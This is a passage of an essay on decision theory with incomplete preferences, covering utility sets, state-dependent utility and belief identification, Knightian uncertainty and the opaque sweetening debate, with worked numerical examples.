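| David's probability, Clara's utility (30%, 0.1) | 0.040 | 0.0825 |

Clara and David both prefer the first bet, but anyone who used the averages of their probabilities and utilities would choose the second. This can happen because a bet's value depends on probability times utility, and multiplying the averages need not give the average of Clara's and David's values. Seidenfeld and colleagues cite a general theorem from their earlier work that if two people have different beliefs and different utilities but rank at least one pair of prizes the same way, the only combinations of a probability and a utility function that respect all their shared strict preferences are their own two.

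The last row of the table shows a different mistake. An analyst who stores the probabilities and utilities in separate lists, and requires every combination to agree, will lose the shared preference for the first bet. According to Nau, separate lists arise naturally in practice because people often assess probabilities and utilities independently, but no compelling axioms support them.

Using a pair of a probability distribution and a utility function also assumes that each prize is worth the same in every state. The usual axiom for this is state-independence. If someone gives rain a positive probability and finds one lottery at least as good as another conditional on rain, she must also find it at least as good conditional on dry weather. With complete preferences, this axiom and the others yield exactly one pair. Nau found that without completeness, the axiom guarantees only that at least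 one pair fits the preferences, and the set that represents them may also need functions in which the utility of a prize varies with the state. The axiom works by extending conditional preferences that the person already has, and someone with many gaps in her preferences may have few of these.

In one of Nau's examples, the usual axioms imply that a lottery is at least as good as a 50 percent chance of the best prize, but not that it is as good as any higher chance. Yet every pair that fits the stated preferences makes the lottery at least as good as a 56.4 percent chance. The axioms therefore leave the lottery unranked against a 55 percent chance, although every pair ranks it higher. Nau closes this gap with a stronger axiom, which also carries over preferences that appear only as part of a mixture. He mentions that Seidenfeld would instead infer a preference wherever the axioms rule out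 the opposite one. Either remedy adds comparisons based on the assumption that the value of a prize does not depend on the state.

We cannot check that assumption from preferences alone. Nau points out that valuing prizes more in one state affects choices in exactly the same way as thinking that state more likely. Someone who pays a lot for a bet on rain may expect rain, or money may be worth more to her when it rains. Even with a full record of her preferences, we cannot always tell whether she is undecided in her beliefs or in her tastes.

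### Rankings that hold under all or some functions

Analysts who help people rank options on several criteria use the same idea in a simpler form. *Building a Set of Additive Value Functions Representing a Reference Preorder* (Figueira, Greco and Slowinski, 2007) describes a method in which a person takes a few options she can judge as a whole and compares only the pairs she is sure about. The analyst then considers every value function that fits her answers and adds up a separate score for each criterion, where no score falls when the criterion improves. One option is *necessarily* at least as good as another if its value is at least as high under all these functions, and *possibly* at least as good if this is true under at least one.

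For the two jobs, column 1 is income and column 2 is family time. Before the person has answered any questions, A is necessarily better than A−, assuming that more of either criterion is strictly better. A and B are each possibly at least as good as the other. Suppose she then says she prefers a job with 8 for income and 2 for family time to one with 4 for income and 8 for family time. A is at least as good as the first job on both criteria, and B is no better than the second on either, so A is now necessarily better than B. A− is still not necessarily better than B, because it has only 1 for family time, and her answer leaves open how much worse 1 is than 2.

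x is necessarily at least as good as y if the value of x minus the value of y is zero or more under every compatible function, which a computer checks by finding the smallest possible difference. x is possibly at least as good as y if the largest possible difference is zero or more. Finding either difference is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The necessary ranking is a partial order, apart from any ties, while the possible ranking compares every pair, often in both directions. The person can see which rankings follow from her answers, then revise those answers or add more. She can also say that she prefers x to y at least as strongly as w to z, which further narrows the set of compatible functions.

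A necessary ranking still depends on which functions the analyst admits. Cailloux and Destercke give an example with three criteria, in which a person prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0). If a value that two options share never affects how they compare, she must also prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). She never made this second comparison, and it has a basis in her preferences only if the first criterion doesn't change how she weighs the other two.

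A gap in a necessary ranking may not be a gap in the person's preferences. The analyst may assume that she has a complete ranking and he has seen only part of it, or he may believe that some outcomes are incomparable for her. Cailloux and Destercke show that the same observation supports different conclusions under these two assumptions. Suppose we learn that A is maximal among the three outcomes, and leave ties aside. If her ranking is complete, she prefers A to B, but if some outcomes may be incomparable for her, we know only that she does not prefer B to A. An analyst who assumes a complete ranking can keep asking questions until only one ranking is left, whereas one who believes some outcomes are incomparable should expect some questions to have no answer.

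### What it costs to keep a set

A set takes more questions to establish than a single function. With complete preferences, we can find the utility of a middle prize by asking what chance of the best prize would be just as good. If the person's preferences have a gap there, we need both the highest chance she ranks at or below the prize and the lowest chance she ranks at or above it. As Clara and David's bets showed, we still cannot work out from these limits which utilities and probabilities belong together. Because direct questions about weights and thresholds take a lot of mental effort, Figueira and colleagues ask people to compare whole options instead.

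Keeping the partial order also takes more computation. One utility function for 50 options is a list of 50 numbers. The necessary ranking may require a linear program for each of the 2,450 ordered pairs of options, and a new answer can mean solving them again. Sets of probability-utility pairs are harder to compute with, because a pair that lies between two acceptable ones may be unacceptable. Nau's example has only three states and three prizes, but he had to solve 14 linear programs to confirm that the usual state-independence axiom added nothing, and he needed nonlinear programming to find the 56.4 percent figure.

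The answers may also be too indecisive to be useful. Figueira and colleagues observe that most pairs usually stay unranked if we rank options only when one is at least as good on every criterion. With five criteria whose values are unrelated and never tie, one option beats the other on all five in only one pair out of sixteen. Adding functions to a set can remove rankings but never create them, so an analyst who takes more care to avoid unfounded comparisons can recommend less. Someone who has to take one of A, A− and B today can use the two columns to rule out A−, but not to choose between A and B.

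## Average over states of the world with probabilities

When the two columns are states of the world, an agent needs only a probability for each state to choose between A and B. Perplexed's "just in time" claim relies on this, because the agent stores the table and averages each row only when it has to decide. We can test this on the Saturday outing, where column 1 is dry weather and column 2 is rain. A is the picnic, A− is the picnic with a parking fee, and B is the museum.

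Let p be the probability of dry weather. The picnic (A) is worth 10 if it is dry and 2 if it rains, so its expected utility is 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p. The same calculation gives 1 + 8p for A− and 8 − 5p for B. The expected utility of A is always one unit higher than that of A−. B has the same expected utility as A at p = 6/13 (about 46 percent) and the same as A− at p = 7/13 (about 54 percent).

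| Probability of dry weather | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 6/13 | B, A, A− |
| Between 6/13 and 7/13 | A, B, A− |
| Above 7/13 | A, A−, B |

These are the three linear extensions of the partial order, and the two thresholds give the two completions that contain a tie. Every completion therefore corresponds to some belief about the weather. If the person thinks dry weather has a 50 percent chance, that belief gives her a reason to put the museum between the two picnics, so the comparisons that averaging adds are not noise. The programmer who ranked the shop's discount rules by their order in the file had no such reason.

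With more options, averaging also excludes some completions. Suppose she could go to a café, worth 6 in dry weather and 5 in rain. Nothing in the table beats the café in both columns, so some completions put it first. But its expected utility is 5 + p, and at every p either the picnic or the museum does better. This is because choosing at random between them, with a 45 percent chance of the picnic, would be worth 6.15 in dry weather and 5.3 in rain, which is more than the café in both cases.

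### Order within each state is not enough

All these sums require cardinal utilities, but Perplexed's agent stores only ordinal ones. Tripling column 2 would therefore represent its preferences equally well, and would give 6 for A, 3 for A− and 24 for B. At p = 0.5, the original averages are 6 for A, 5.5 for B and 5 for A−. With column 2 tripled, they are 13.5 for B, 8 for A and 6 for A−, so B, the museum, moves from second place to first.

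The agent could use order alone, by preferring whichever option is more likely to turn out better. It would then rank the picnic above the museum when p is more than one half. But the picnic with the parking fee also beats the museum whenever it is dry, so the museum can never rank between the two picnics. When p is exactly one half, the museum ties with both picnics, which violates transitivity because the picnic without the fee is better than the one with it in any weather.

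With more options, this rule can even produce a cycle. *Decision-making Under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (2013) gives an example with three options and six states, in which f is better than g with probability 5/9, g is better than h with probability 5/9, and h is better than f with probability 5/9. The cycle resembles Condorcet's paradox, where majority votes form a cycle although every voter has a consistent ranking. If we average the example's utilities instead, we get about 9.4 for g, 8.9 for f and −1.1 for h. Averaging removes the cycle, but it ranks g above f only because of the sizes of the numbers.

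So besides storing cardinal utilities, the agent has to know whether a unit of difference in dry weather counts for as much as a unit in rain. It does not need to compare the states themselves, because adding 100 to every number in column 2 raises all three averages by the same amount and doesn't change their order. The person can be unsure whether she enjoys rainy Saturdays as much as dry ones, but she has to know how the 7 units she gains by picking the picnic in dry weather compare with the 6 she gains by picking the museum in rain.

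There is a good argument for a weighted average rather than another rule, but it assumes this common scale. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) study ways to combine experts' rankings in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*. They require that if two groups with no members in common both find x at least as good as y, the merged group does too, and strictly prefers x if either group does. When the experts' rankings are varied enough, only weighted averages satisfy this, and each expert keeps the same relative weight in every group.

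If states replace the experts, the requirement is that someone who prefers the picnic if it is dry, and also if it rains, must prefer it before she knows the weather. That is hard to reject, but the proof also assumes that the rankings share a scale, on which one agreed improvement counts as one unit in every ranking. In the original table, avoiding the parking fee could be that improvement, since it is worth 1 in either weather. In the tripled table it is worth 1 when dry and 3 in rain, and the theorem does not determine which table describes the person.

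### The same choices fit many beliefs

We can't find the right table by watching what she chooses. With p = 0.75, the tripled table gives 9 for A, 8.25 for B and 7.5 for A−, which are 1.5 times the values in the original table at p = 0.5. The factor would be the same for any other outing and for any lottery over outings, so no choice among them could show whether she thinks dry weather and rain equally likely, or thinks dry weather three times as likely but cares three times as much about what she does when it rains. As Nau's point about bets on rain implies, her preferences fix only the product of probability and utility.

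*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2025) gives the general rule. If some probabilities and utilities fit a person's choices, any other probabilities that give every state some chance can fit them equally well. We only have to multiply the utilities in each state by that state's old probability divided by its new one. Economists call this the identification problem of state-dependent utility.

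His main example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within the year. Suppose she values money in proportion to its amount, and is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 percent chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If a dollar is then worth nine times as much to her, her indifference implies a 50 percent chance, and if it is worth 81 times as much, a 10 percent chance.

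The example goes back to letters between Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability has this gap. Savage called the problem serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". The usual response is to assume that utility does not depend on the state, which leaves only one set of probabilities that fits the preferences.

Choices can sometimes refute that assumption. If the woman gambles with money only when her husband is well, no single utility function for money can describe her choices in both states. But choices cannot confirm the assumption, because a state-independent utility function may fit everything she does even if her actual utility for money depends on the state.

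Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1990 that the assumption that utility does not depend on the state is ambiguous even for money. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen next month, and someone is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first case and a dollar in the second. If we assume that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks them equally likely. But she must also be indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second. If we assume instead that a yen is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks the first case twice as likely as the second. Under either assumption utility does not depend on the state, and both fit her choices.

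### Asking different questions

Choices among ordinary options are not enough to separate belief from utility. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane let the person compare lotteries in different states, such as a lottery over outings on a dry day with one over outings on a wet day. Edi Karni and co-authors had proposed in 1983 that she say what she would choose if the states had some stated probability. For the Saturday outing, one such question is enough to tell the two tables apart, because at a stated 50 percent chance of rain the picnic ranks first under the original table and the museum ranks first under the tripled table.

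*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) takes this approach and has the decision maker rank probability distributions over potential outcomes, meaning what would happen under each possible decision. Her rankings determine her utility function except for its zero point and unit. The drawback of richer rankings is that many of the comparisons are hypothetical. Tsakas complains that this makes the earlier methods cumbersome. People also don't have to live with the consequences of their hypothetical answers.

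His own method avoids this by having her bet on a different fact, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband enters a trial in which he has a 50 percent chance of getting a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he got. Her bets on whether he got the drug, conditional on his recovery or on his paralysis, should therefore reveal her beliefs without the distortion.

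We learn from such bets that she gives an 80 percent chance that he had the drug if he recovers, and 40 percent if he does not. If r is her overall probability that he recovers, then 0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) must equal 0.5, the announced probability that he had the drug, so r is 0.25. Her probability that he had the placebo and recovers is therefore 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05. Dividing by 0.5, the probability that he had the placebo, gives a 10 percent chance of recovery on the placebo. Since she believes that a placebo changes nothing, this was also her probability of his recovery before anyone mentioned the trial.

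The method needs four conditions. The wife must not care about the proxy once she knows the state, some result of the proxy must leave her original belief unchanged, she must accept the announced 50 percent, and her two conditional answers must differ. Only the last can be tested, and only if the first holds. Tsakas acknowledges this and compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, which researchers choose because its assumptions are easier to defend. For instance, if the wife suspects that placebos help, the researcher can ask about a harmless gene that half of all men carry and that correlates with recovery.

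This seems to me an improvement only in that the new assumptions are easier to believe. Small errors can matter. If she had said 70 percent instead of 80, the result would be 20 percent instead of 10. The method also assumes that a person has a single probability in mind. If someone could say only "between 70 and 80," we would get a range.

A less ambitious test needs only one more question. In *Identification of misreported beliefs*, Tsakas (2021) considers a Democrat who is offered a prize for accuracy and reports her probability that the Democratic candidate will win. She then chooses between two coin tosses. The first gives her both the prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign, or neither. The second gives her either the prize or the donation, but not both. The donation makes a Democratic victory more likely, so if she values the prize more when her candidate wins, she will prefer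 the first toss. That preference would also have led her to report too high a probability. Her report was therefore higher than her actual belief if she chooses the first toss, lower if she chooses the second, and accurate if she is indifferent. The test does not show how much she misreported.

### What waiting gains

Whether this problem matters depends on what we want the probabilities for. Tsakas (2022) reports in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* that some theorists thought it harmless, because every pair of probabilities and utilities that fits the choices predicts them equally well. He answers that people also use beliefs for other purposes. For example, an investor may ask a property expert how he expects house prices to change because she wants to invest, not to predict what he will buy.

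An agent that waits for evidence can face the same problem. Suppose a program has learned the person's tastes from her choices, and has stored the tripled table with p = 0.75 when the original table with p = 0.5 is correct. On Saturday morning she sees a kind of cloud that she has heard is twice as common before dry days as before wet ones. Updating by Bayes' rule doubles the odds of dry weather in both descriptions, so both still lead to the same choices. But if the weather service announces a 60 percent chance of dry weather and the program puts that number straight into its table, the choices differ. The correct table gives 6.8 for the picnic and 5 for the museum, while the stored one gives 8.4 for the picnic and 11.4 for the museum, so the program wrongly sends her to the museum. The error had not affected any earlier choice, but it affects this one because the new probability came from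 outside.

If the scales are right, we can calculate the value of waiting for a forecast. At p = 0.5 she would go on the picnic, for an expected utility of 6. With a perfect forecast she would go on the picnic if it is dry and to the museum if it rains, for an average of 9, so the forecast is worth 3 units to her. Suppose instead that the forecast will move p to either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal chances. She would choose the picnic at 0.7, worth 7.6, and the museum at 0.3, worth 6.5, for an average of 7.05, so this forecast is worth 1.05. A forecast that will move p only to 0.52 or 0.48 is worth nothing, because she would go on the picnic either way. If museum tickets may sell out by Saturday, she has to weigh that risk against the gain from waiting.

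Perplexed is also right that the stored table survives the decision. The three averages at p = 0.5 cannot replace it. The museum and an outing worth 5.5 in any weather both average 5.5, but once rain is certain, the museum is worth 8 and the other outing is still worth 5.5. Somebody who kept only the averages could not rerank the outings when the forecast changed. But keeping the table protects the information even if the agent averages. It could average on Monday and again on Saturday and lose nothing, as long as it kept the table and did not commit itself in between.

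### When no single probability is justified

All this assumes that the agent has a number for p when she needs one. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (first circulated in 1986), Bewley (2002) turned this distinction into a rule. As in the earlier model of undecided beliefs, the decision maker prefers one option to another only if it does better under every probability distribution in a set. Her preferences are complete only if the set contains a single distribution.

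Bewley assumes, as Perplexed does, that preferences are complete within each state, so all the gaps come from unknown probabilities. If the person's range for p runs from 50 to 70 percent, all of it lies above 6/13, the threshold for the picnic without the parking fee, so she prefers that picnic to the museum. But the range includes 7/13, the threshold for the picnic with the fee, so she cannot rank that one against the museum. The earlier range of 40 to 60 percent includes both thresholds, so she cannot rank either picnic against the museum.

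Evidence can still help her rank the outings. Under this rule she updates every probability in the set. If her range is 40 to 60 percent and she sees the cloud that is twice as common before dry days, the range moves to about 57 to 75 percent. That is entirely above 7/13, so she can rank all three outings. If the cloud were only 1.2 times as common before dry days, the range would move to about 44 to 64 percent and both gaps in her ranking would remain.

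Such evidence never reduces her range to a single number. It multiplies the highest and lowest odds by the same factor, so the highest remain 2.25 times the lowest. It can only move the range clear of the thresholds, which may not happen before Saturday.

She could then pick a number from the range to get an answer. With 50 percent she goes on the picnic, and with 45 percent she goes to the museum. If nothing in her evidence favours one number over the other, her comparison of the picnic and the museum is as baseless as the order of the rules in the shop's file, and pjeby's complaint about noise applies fully. Waiting has only postponed the arbitrary step. A defender of single probabilities would reply that she has to go somewhere, and that acting always means betting on some number. But going on the picnic commits her only to treating p as at least 6/13 on this occasion. It does not show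 that she believed any particular number, or that she should use the same one next week.

Bewley leaves the preferences incomplete and settles the choice with an assumption of inertia, by which a person keeps her current plan unless she prefers an alternative. Two people with the same range of 40 to 60 percent therefore choose differently if one had planned the picnic and the other the museum. Without inertia, he notes, choices between incomparable options would be arbitrary. He claims that rationality permits inertia, not that it requires it. The choice now depends on the person's earlier plan, which is not in any table of outcomes and probabilities.

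He defends the rule partly by pointing to how people behave. On the standard theory, two people with the same goals and information who still prefer different decisions must have different probabilities, and should be glad to bet with each other. Yet people often disagree and rarely bet outside casinos and racetracks. Under his rule, someone who puts the probability of dry weather between 40 and 60 percent will pay less than 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is dry, and will sell one only for more than 60 cents. Two people will bet with each other only if one's lowest probability is higher than the other's highest.

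Suspicion that the other side knows more could also explain the missing bets. Bewley finds this hard to reconcile with how fond people are of their own decisions, but they may simply dislike gambling. He grants that only careful empirical work can settle whether the theory describes behaviour. The argument that no single number is justified does not depend on whether it does.

### Is a preference that varies with the weather incomplete?

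Someone who prefers the picnic if it is dry and the museum if it rains may also have a probability of rain and know how the picnic's advantage in dry weather compares with the museum's advantage in rain. She then has a complete preference between the outings, even if she has not yet calculated it. The partial order in the table lists only the comparisons that hold at every probability. It leaves the picnic and the museum unranked because it does not record her belief about the weather.

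Perplexed therefore conceded too much by accepting pjeby's premise. The agent that averages "just in time" has complete preferences and only calculates them late. It loses nothing by waiting, because its table and its probability already determine every comparison it will make. This design is coherent, but it does not answer pjeby.

Even with complete preferences in each state, gaps can remain because her beliefs may be a range, as in Bewley's theory, or because she may have no settled view of how much a better outing in the rain matters compared with a better one in dry weather. Suppose she finds both the original and the tripled table acceptable, along with every multiple in between. Then even an exact and well-founded probability of 50 percent would not help her, since different outings come first in the two tables. The whole order is the same in both tables only if the chance of dry weather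 is below 6/13 or above 7/9. Between those figures, she has to decide how much the rain matters to her.

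## Average when the outcomes themselves cannot be ranked

The columns again stand for income and family time, so A is the well-paid job and B is the one that leaves more time. We add B−, worth 2 and 7, which is slightly worse than B on both values. After a coin toss that the person did not see, an employer put a contract for one job in each of two sealed boxes.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | A (10, 2) | B (3, 8) |
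| Right box | B− (2, 7) | A− (9, 1) |

She may take one box. If the coin landed heads, she is choosing between A and B− and prefers neither, because A pays more and B− leaves more time. If it landed tails, she is choosing between B and A−, and again she prefers neither. So she knows before she opens a box that she will have no preference between the two contracts.

Yet if the coin is fair, the left box is worth 6.5 in income and 5 in family time on average, against 5.5 and 4 for the right box. The left box is better by 1 on both values, so she prefers it under the utility set rule. She need not decide how much income matters relative to family time, because any positive weights give the same answer. Averaging ranks the boxes even though their outcomes are unranked in each state, whereas in the weather example the outcomes were fully ranked in each state.

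If the coin is fair, she doesn't need the numbers. The left box offers an even chance of A or B, and the right box an even chance of A− or B−. Any utility function that puts A above A− and B above B− therefore gives the left box the higher expected utility.

### When the coin is biased

Let p be the probability of heads. In income, the left box is worth 3 + 7p and the right box 9 − 7p, so the left box is ahead when p is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. In family time, the left box is worth 8 − 6p and the right box 1 + 6p, so the left box is ahead when p is below 7/12, or about 58 percent. Between these two probabilities, she prefers the left box because it is ahead on both values. Outside that range, each box is ahead on one value, and she cannot rank the boxes.

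Averaging therefore reduces the incompleteness but doesn't remove it, and the size of the reduction depends on how much better A and B are than A− and B−. If they were better by only 0.1 on each value, she could rank the boxes only when p was between about 49.3 and 50.8 percent.

The band also depends on the columns being cardinal. At p = 0.55 the left box averages 6.85 and 4.7 in the two columns, against 5.15 and 4.3 for the right box. But if she has told us only that she prefers A to A− and B to B−, we could also assign 2 to A, 1 to A−, 100 to B and 99 to B−. The right box then averages about 54.9 and the left box 46.1. With only those two preferences to go on, even the slightest bias in the coin leaves the boxes unranked.

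### Should she take the better prospect?

Philosophers call this case opaque sweetening because one box contains a small improvement, the sweetener, and its main content is hidden. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) started the debate with a person who has no preference between two items, even after a slight improvement to either one. A coin toss decides which item goes in which of two boxes, and the right-hand box also gets a dollar. In our example, the left box is sweetened.

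Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, set out Hare's arguments on both sides. One argument for the sweetened box is that the dollar is a reason to take it and there is no reason to take the other. Another starts from a simpler case, in which a single box holds A− or B− with equal chances and the person may have the contract as it stands or with the improvement. Obviously she should take the improvement. But her choice there, as in the two-box case, is between an even chance of A or B and an even chance of A− or B−. If only the chances of the outcomes matter, she should take the sweetened box as well.

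Hare leaned towards this view and built a rule on it called *prospectism*. An option is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one completion of the person's preferences. With a fair coin, no completion gives the right box the higher expected utility.

The opposing argument is that if she could look inside, she would have no preference and would be free to take either box. She already knows this, so she may defer to her better-informed self and take either one now. Hare also worked out a rule for this view, *deferentialism*, which lets her use a different completion in each state. She can judge heads by family time alone, which puts the right box ahead by 5, and tails by income alone, which puts it ahead by 6, so she may take it.

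Hare eventually rejected deferentialism, and Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, shows how much it permits. Mira, for example, collects marbles and matchsticks and has no settled rate of exchange between them. She can toss a coin to win a hundred matchsticks or lose one, with no marbles at stake. Deferentialism lets her refuse, because she may give matchsticks almost no weight in the state where she would win them and almost full weight in the state where she would lose one.

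Bales and colleagues defend a simpler principle, which they call Competitiveness. An option is competitive if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than any alternative's, and competitive options are always permissible. Both boxes are competitive, so she may take either.

They reply to the argument from reasons by saying that an extra dollar is better only if other things are equal, and here they never are, because whoever gets the dollar forgoes a different item of great value. In their counterexample, a charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets one for a casual clothes shop, then adds a dollar to the right box. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box and the charity also adds a suit to both boxes. The recipient strongly prefers the casual voucher with a suit to anything that includes the other voucher, so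 the left box seems better. But both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, so if we count these separately, only the dollar distinguishes the boxes, and it favors the right one. The counterexample refutes counting items one at a time, but not comparing whole outcomes, since the right box gives no chance of anything as good as the casual voucher with a suit.

They also object to the comparison with the single box. There the person should take the improvement however likely each item is, whereas prospectism requires taking the sweetened one of two boxes only if the chances are exactly even. They find this mismatch suspicious, but we should expect it if the argument rests on the chances of the outcomes, because with a biased coin the two boxes no longer offer matching chances. And if the person has cardinal values like those in our columns, the requirement holds over a range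 of probabilities.

### The case for stochastic dominance

One gamble *stochastically dominates* another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. Stochastic Dominance requires us to prefer the dominating gamble. Miriam Schoenfield had accused people who insist on the sweetened box of making a fetish of expected value. Lederman reports that Ralf Bader replied in 2018 that Stochastic Dominance alone requires choosing that box, so these people can defend their choice by comparing the chances of getting something better, without using expected values.

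The definition of dominance has to change when some outcomes are unranked. Compare a gamble that gives (2, 2) with probability 70 percent and (0, 0) otherwise with one that gives (2, 2), (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal chances. By the usual definition the first gamble dominates, although it has a 30 percent chance of an outcome worse than anything in the second. Lederman, following Jeffrey Russell, instead divides both gambles into parts with equal probabilities and pairs the parts. One gamble dominates if some pairing makes it at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. With a fair coin, the left box passes this stricter test, because we can pair A with A− and B with B−. If heads has a probability of 55 percent, we have to pair A with B− for the remaining 10 percent of the probability, so the left box no longer dominates and her preference for it depends on the sizes of the numbers.

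Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the principle and reject Competitiveness, which they call Statewise Maximality. They first argue against deferring to one's informed self. Suppose one ticket gives A if a fair coin lands heads and A− if it lands tails, and another gives A− on heads and A on tails. A person should be indifferent between the tickets now, even though she knows she won't be once she sees the coin. So she cannot defer to every attitude that her informed self is certain to have, and her critics must explain why she may defer to a lack of preference.

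They also ask what would justify Competitiveness. One idea is to count a state in favour of a gamble if its outcome there is better, and to treat a state as neutral if she prefers neither outcome. But this would also support a stronger principle, that she must prefer a gamble that is better in some state and not worse in any. Consider three gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
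|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | A | B | A− |
| Second gamble | A− | A | B |
| Third gamble | B | A− | A |

In state 1, she prefers the outcome of the first gamble to that of the second, and she cannot rank their outcomes in the other two states. Likewise, she prefers the second to the third in state 2, and the third to the first in state 3. The stronger principle makes her preferences circular, although all three gambles offer the same chances of the same outcomes.

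This is a problem for Bales and colleagues, who also find it plausible that a person must choose a competitive option when only some of her options are competitive. In pairwise choices, that rule would lead her through the same cycle. Competitiveness itself avoids the cycle because it only permits options and doesn't require them. Doody (2019), in *Parity, prospects, and predominance*, also objects to prospectism because it can require an option that is no better than the alternative and may well be worse. Francis and Gustafsson reply that Doody's reasons for permitting the alternative are equally reasons for preferring it, which would bring back the cycle.

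Their positive argument has three premises. The first is that preferences are transitive. The second is Savage's sure-thing principle, that states in which two gambles give the same outcome make no difference to how the gambles compare. The third is that if one outcome is at least as good as another on every value, the person does not mind which of the two comes with heads and which with tails. The third premise does not apply directly to A and B, but we can apply it indirectly through a job D that is worth 1 on both values and is worse than both A and B.

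We start from a gamble that gives A, B and D in three equally likely states. Swapping A and D gives D, B, A. Swapping D and B then gives B, D, A, and swapping D and A again gives B, A, D. She is indifferent to each swap, so she is indifferent between the first gamble and the last. The only difference between those two is that A and B have changed places, so she doesn't mind which of A and B comes with heads either. We can therefore swap the contents of the left box, so that it holds B on heads and A on tails. The swapped box is better than the right box in both states, so by transitivity she must also prefer the original left box to the right one.

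Francis and Gustafsson grant that the third premise looks close to what they want to prove. They answer that it covers only outcomes that can be ranked on every value, and that anyone who denies it almost entirely gives up reasoning from chances. A defender of Competitiveness must deny at least one of the three premises.

Lederman raises another problem. In one gamble, Mira loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. If she values each collectible linearly and is neutral about risk, the first gamble is worth nothing to her and the second is worth one marble, so she should prefer the second. But however the coin lands, she may have no preference between the outcomes of the two gambles. Competitiveness then permits her to take the first gamble, even though each gamble involves only one kind of collectible and she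 can rank the prizes within it.

### When neither prize is better but the toss is

Suppose the person currently has job C, worth 6 and 4. She cannot rank it against A, which pays more but leaves less time, or against B, which pays less but leaves more time. She can exchange C for a coin toss between A and B. The toss averages 6.5 and 5, which is better than C on both values, so under the utility set rule she prefers it. But she will end up with either A or B, and she prefers neither to C.

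This preference violates what Lederman calls *Negative Dominance*, the principle that if a person prefers one gamble to another, she prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second. The principle is weaker than Competitiveness. It rules out preferring one gamble to another only when she prefers no prize of the first to any prize of the second, regardless of the states in which the prizes occur. It therefore does not imply that she may take the right box in the earlier case, because the left box may hold A, the right box may hold A−, and she prefers A to A−.

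A defender of Negative Dominance might simply refuse to average values that cannot be traded off. Lederman shows that this is not enough, because two much more modest assumptions lead to the same conflict:

- If the prizes of a gamble differ in only one value, the gamble is exactly as good as its average. Lederman calls this Unidimensional Expectations, and it is nearly the definition of valuing something linearly and being neutral about risk.
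- The independence axiom holds, so mixing two gambles with the same third one never changes how they compare.

The proof uses a fair four-sided die. Each pair of numbers gives the matchsticks and then the marbles that Mira gains or loses.

| Die | Starting game | Improved game | Regrouped game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, −2) |
| 2 | (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (−2, 4) |
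| 4 | (0, −4) | (4, −4) | (4, −2) |

An even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks is as good to Mira as not playing, and so is an even chance of winning or losing four marbles. The starting game is an even mixture of these two gambles, so by independence it is also as good as not playing. The improved game adds four marbles to one loss and four matchsticks to the other, so she must prefer it to not playing.

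In the improved game, rolls 2 and 3 both bring four marbles and differ only in matchsticks. Together they are as good as their average, (−2, 4). Rolls 1 and 4 both bring four matchsticks, and together they are as good as (4, −2). By independence, the improved game is as good as the regrouped game, a coin toss between these two trades. Mira must therefore prefer the toss to not playing. This preference violates Negative Dominance, because she prefers neither trade to what she has.

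The conflict arises even if a person accepts some trade-offs. Mira, for example, would happily give up a match for a hundred marbles. Lederman's companion paper, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), shows that the conflict arises as long as two opposite trades of suitable sizes are unranked against what the person has. The proof also holds if she is averse to risk or cares less about each further marble, provided that every gamble on one value is as good as some fixed amount between its best and worst prizes, and every amount between those prizes is as good as some such gamble.

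### Which principle to give up

The utility sets of Dubra and colleagues satisfy independence, so anyone who uses them and keeps Unidimensional Expectations has to give up Negative Dominance. Lederman finds this result strange. A person offered A, B and C together cannot choose. If we then replace that offer with a choice between C and a coin toss between A and B, only the toss is acceptable, although she doesn't care about coin tosses as such. If neither A nor B is preferable to C, something about the gamble as a whole must explain why she has to prefer it, and Lederman asks what that is.

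One possible explanation is that her gaps are only vagueness, as Espinoza suggested for the small-improvement test. Let w be the weight on income and 1 − w the weight on family time. A beats C when w is above 1/3, and B beats C when w is below 4/7, so at every weight at least one of them is better than C. The toss could then be definitely better than C even though neither prize is. This explanation does not help people who think that their values conflict and that no weight exists, even a vague one.

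She could instead keep Negative Dominance and give up independence. Lederman constructs a theory of this kind, in which a gamble is worth its average only if the person can rank all its prizes. A toss between a job worth 10 and 8 and one worth 3 and 2 also averages 6.5 and 5. Since the first job is better than the second, she values the toss at its average and prefers it to C. The toss between A and B has the same averages, but they don't determine whether she prefers it to C, because she cannot rank A against B. The averages leave out that she will get either high pay with little time or plenty of time with low pay. Lederman proves that this theory is consistent with Stochastic Dominance, so she can take the left box in the opaque case and still keep job C.

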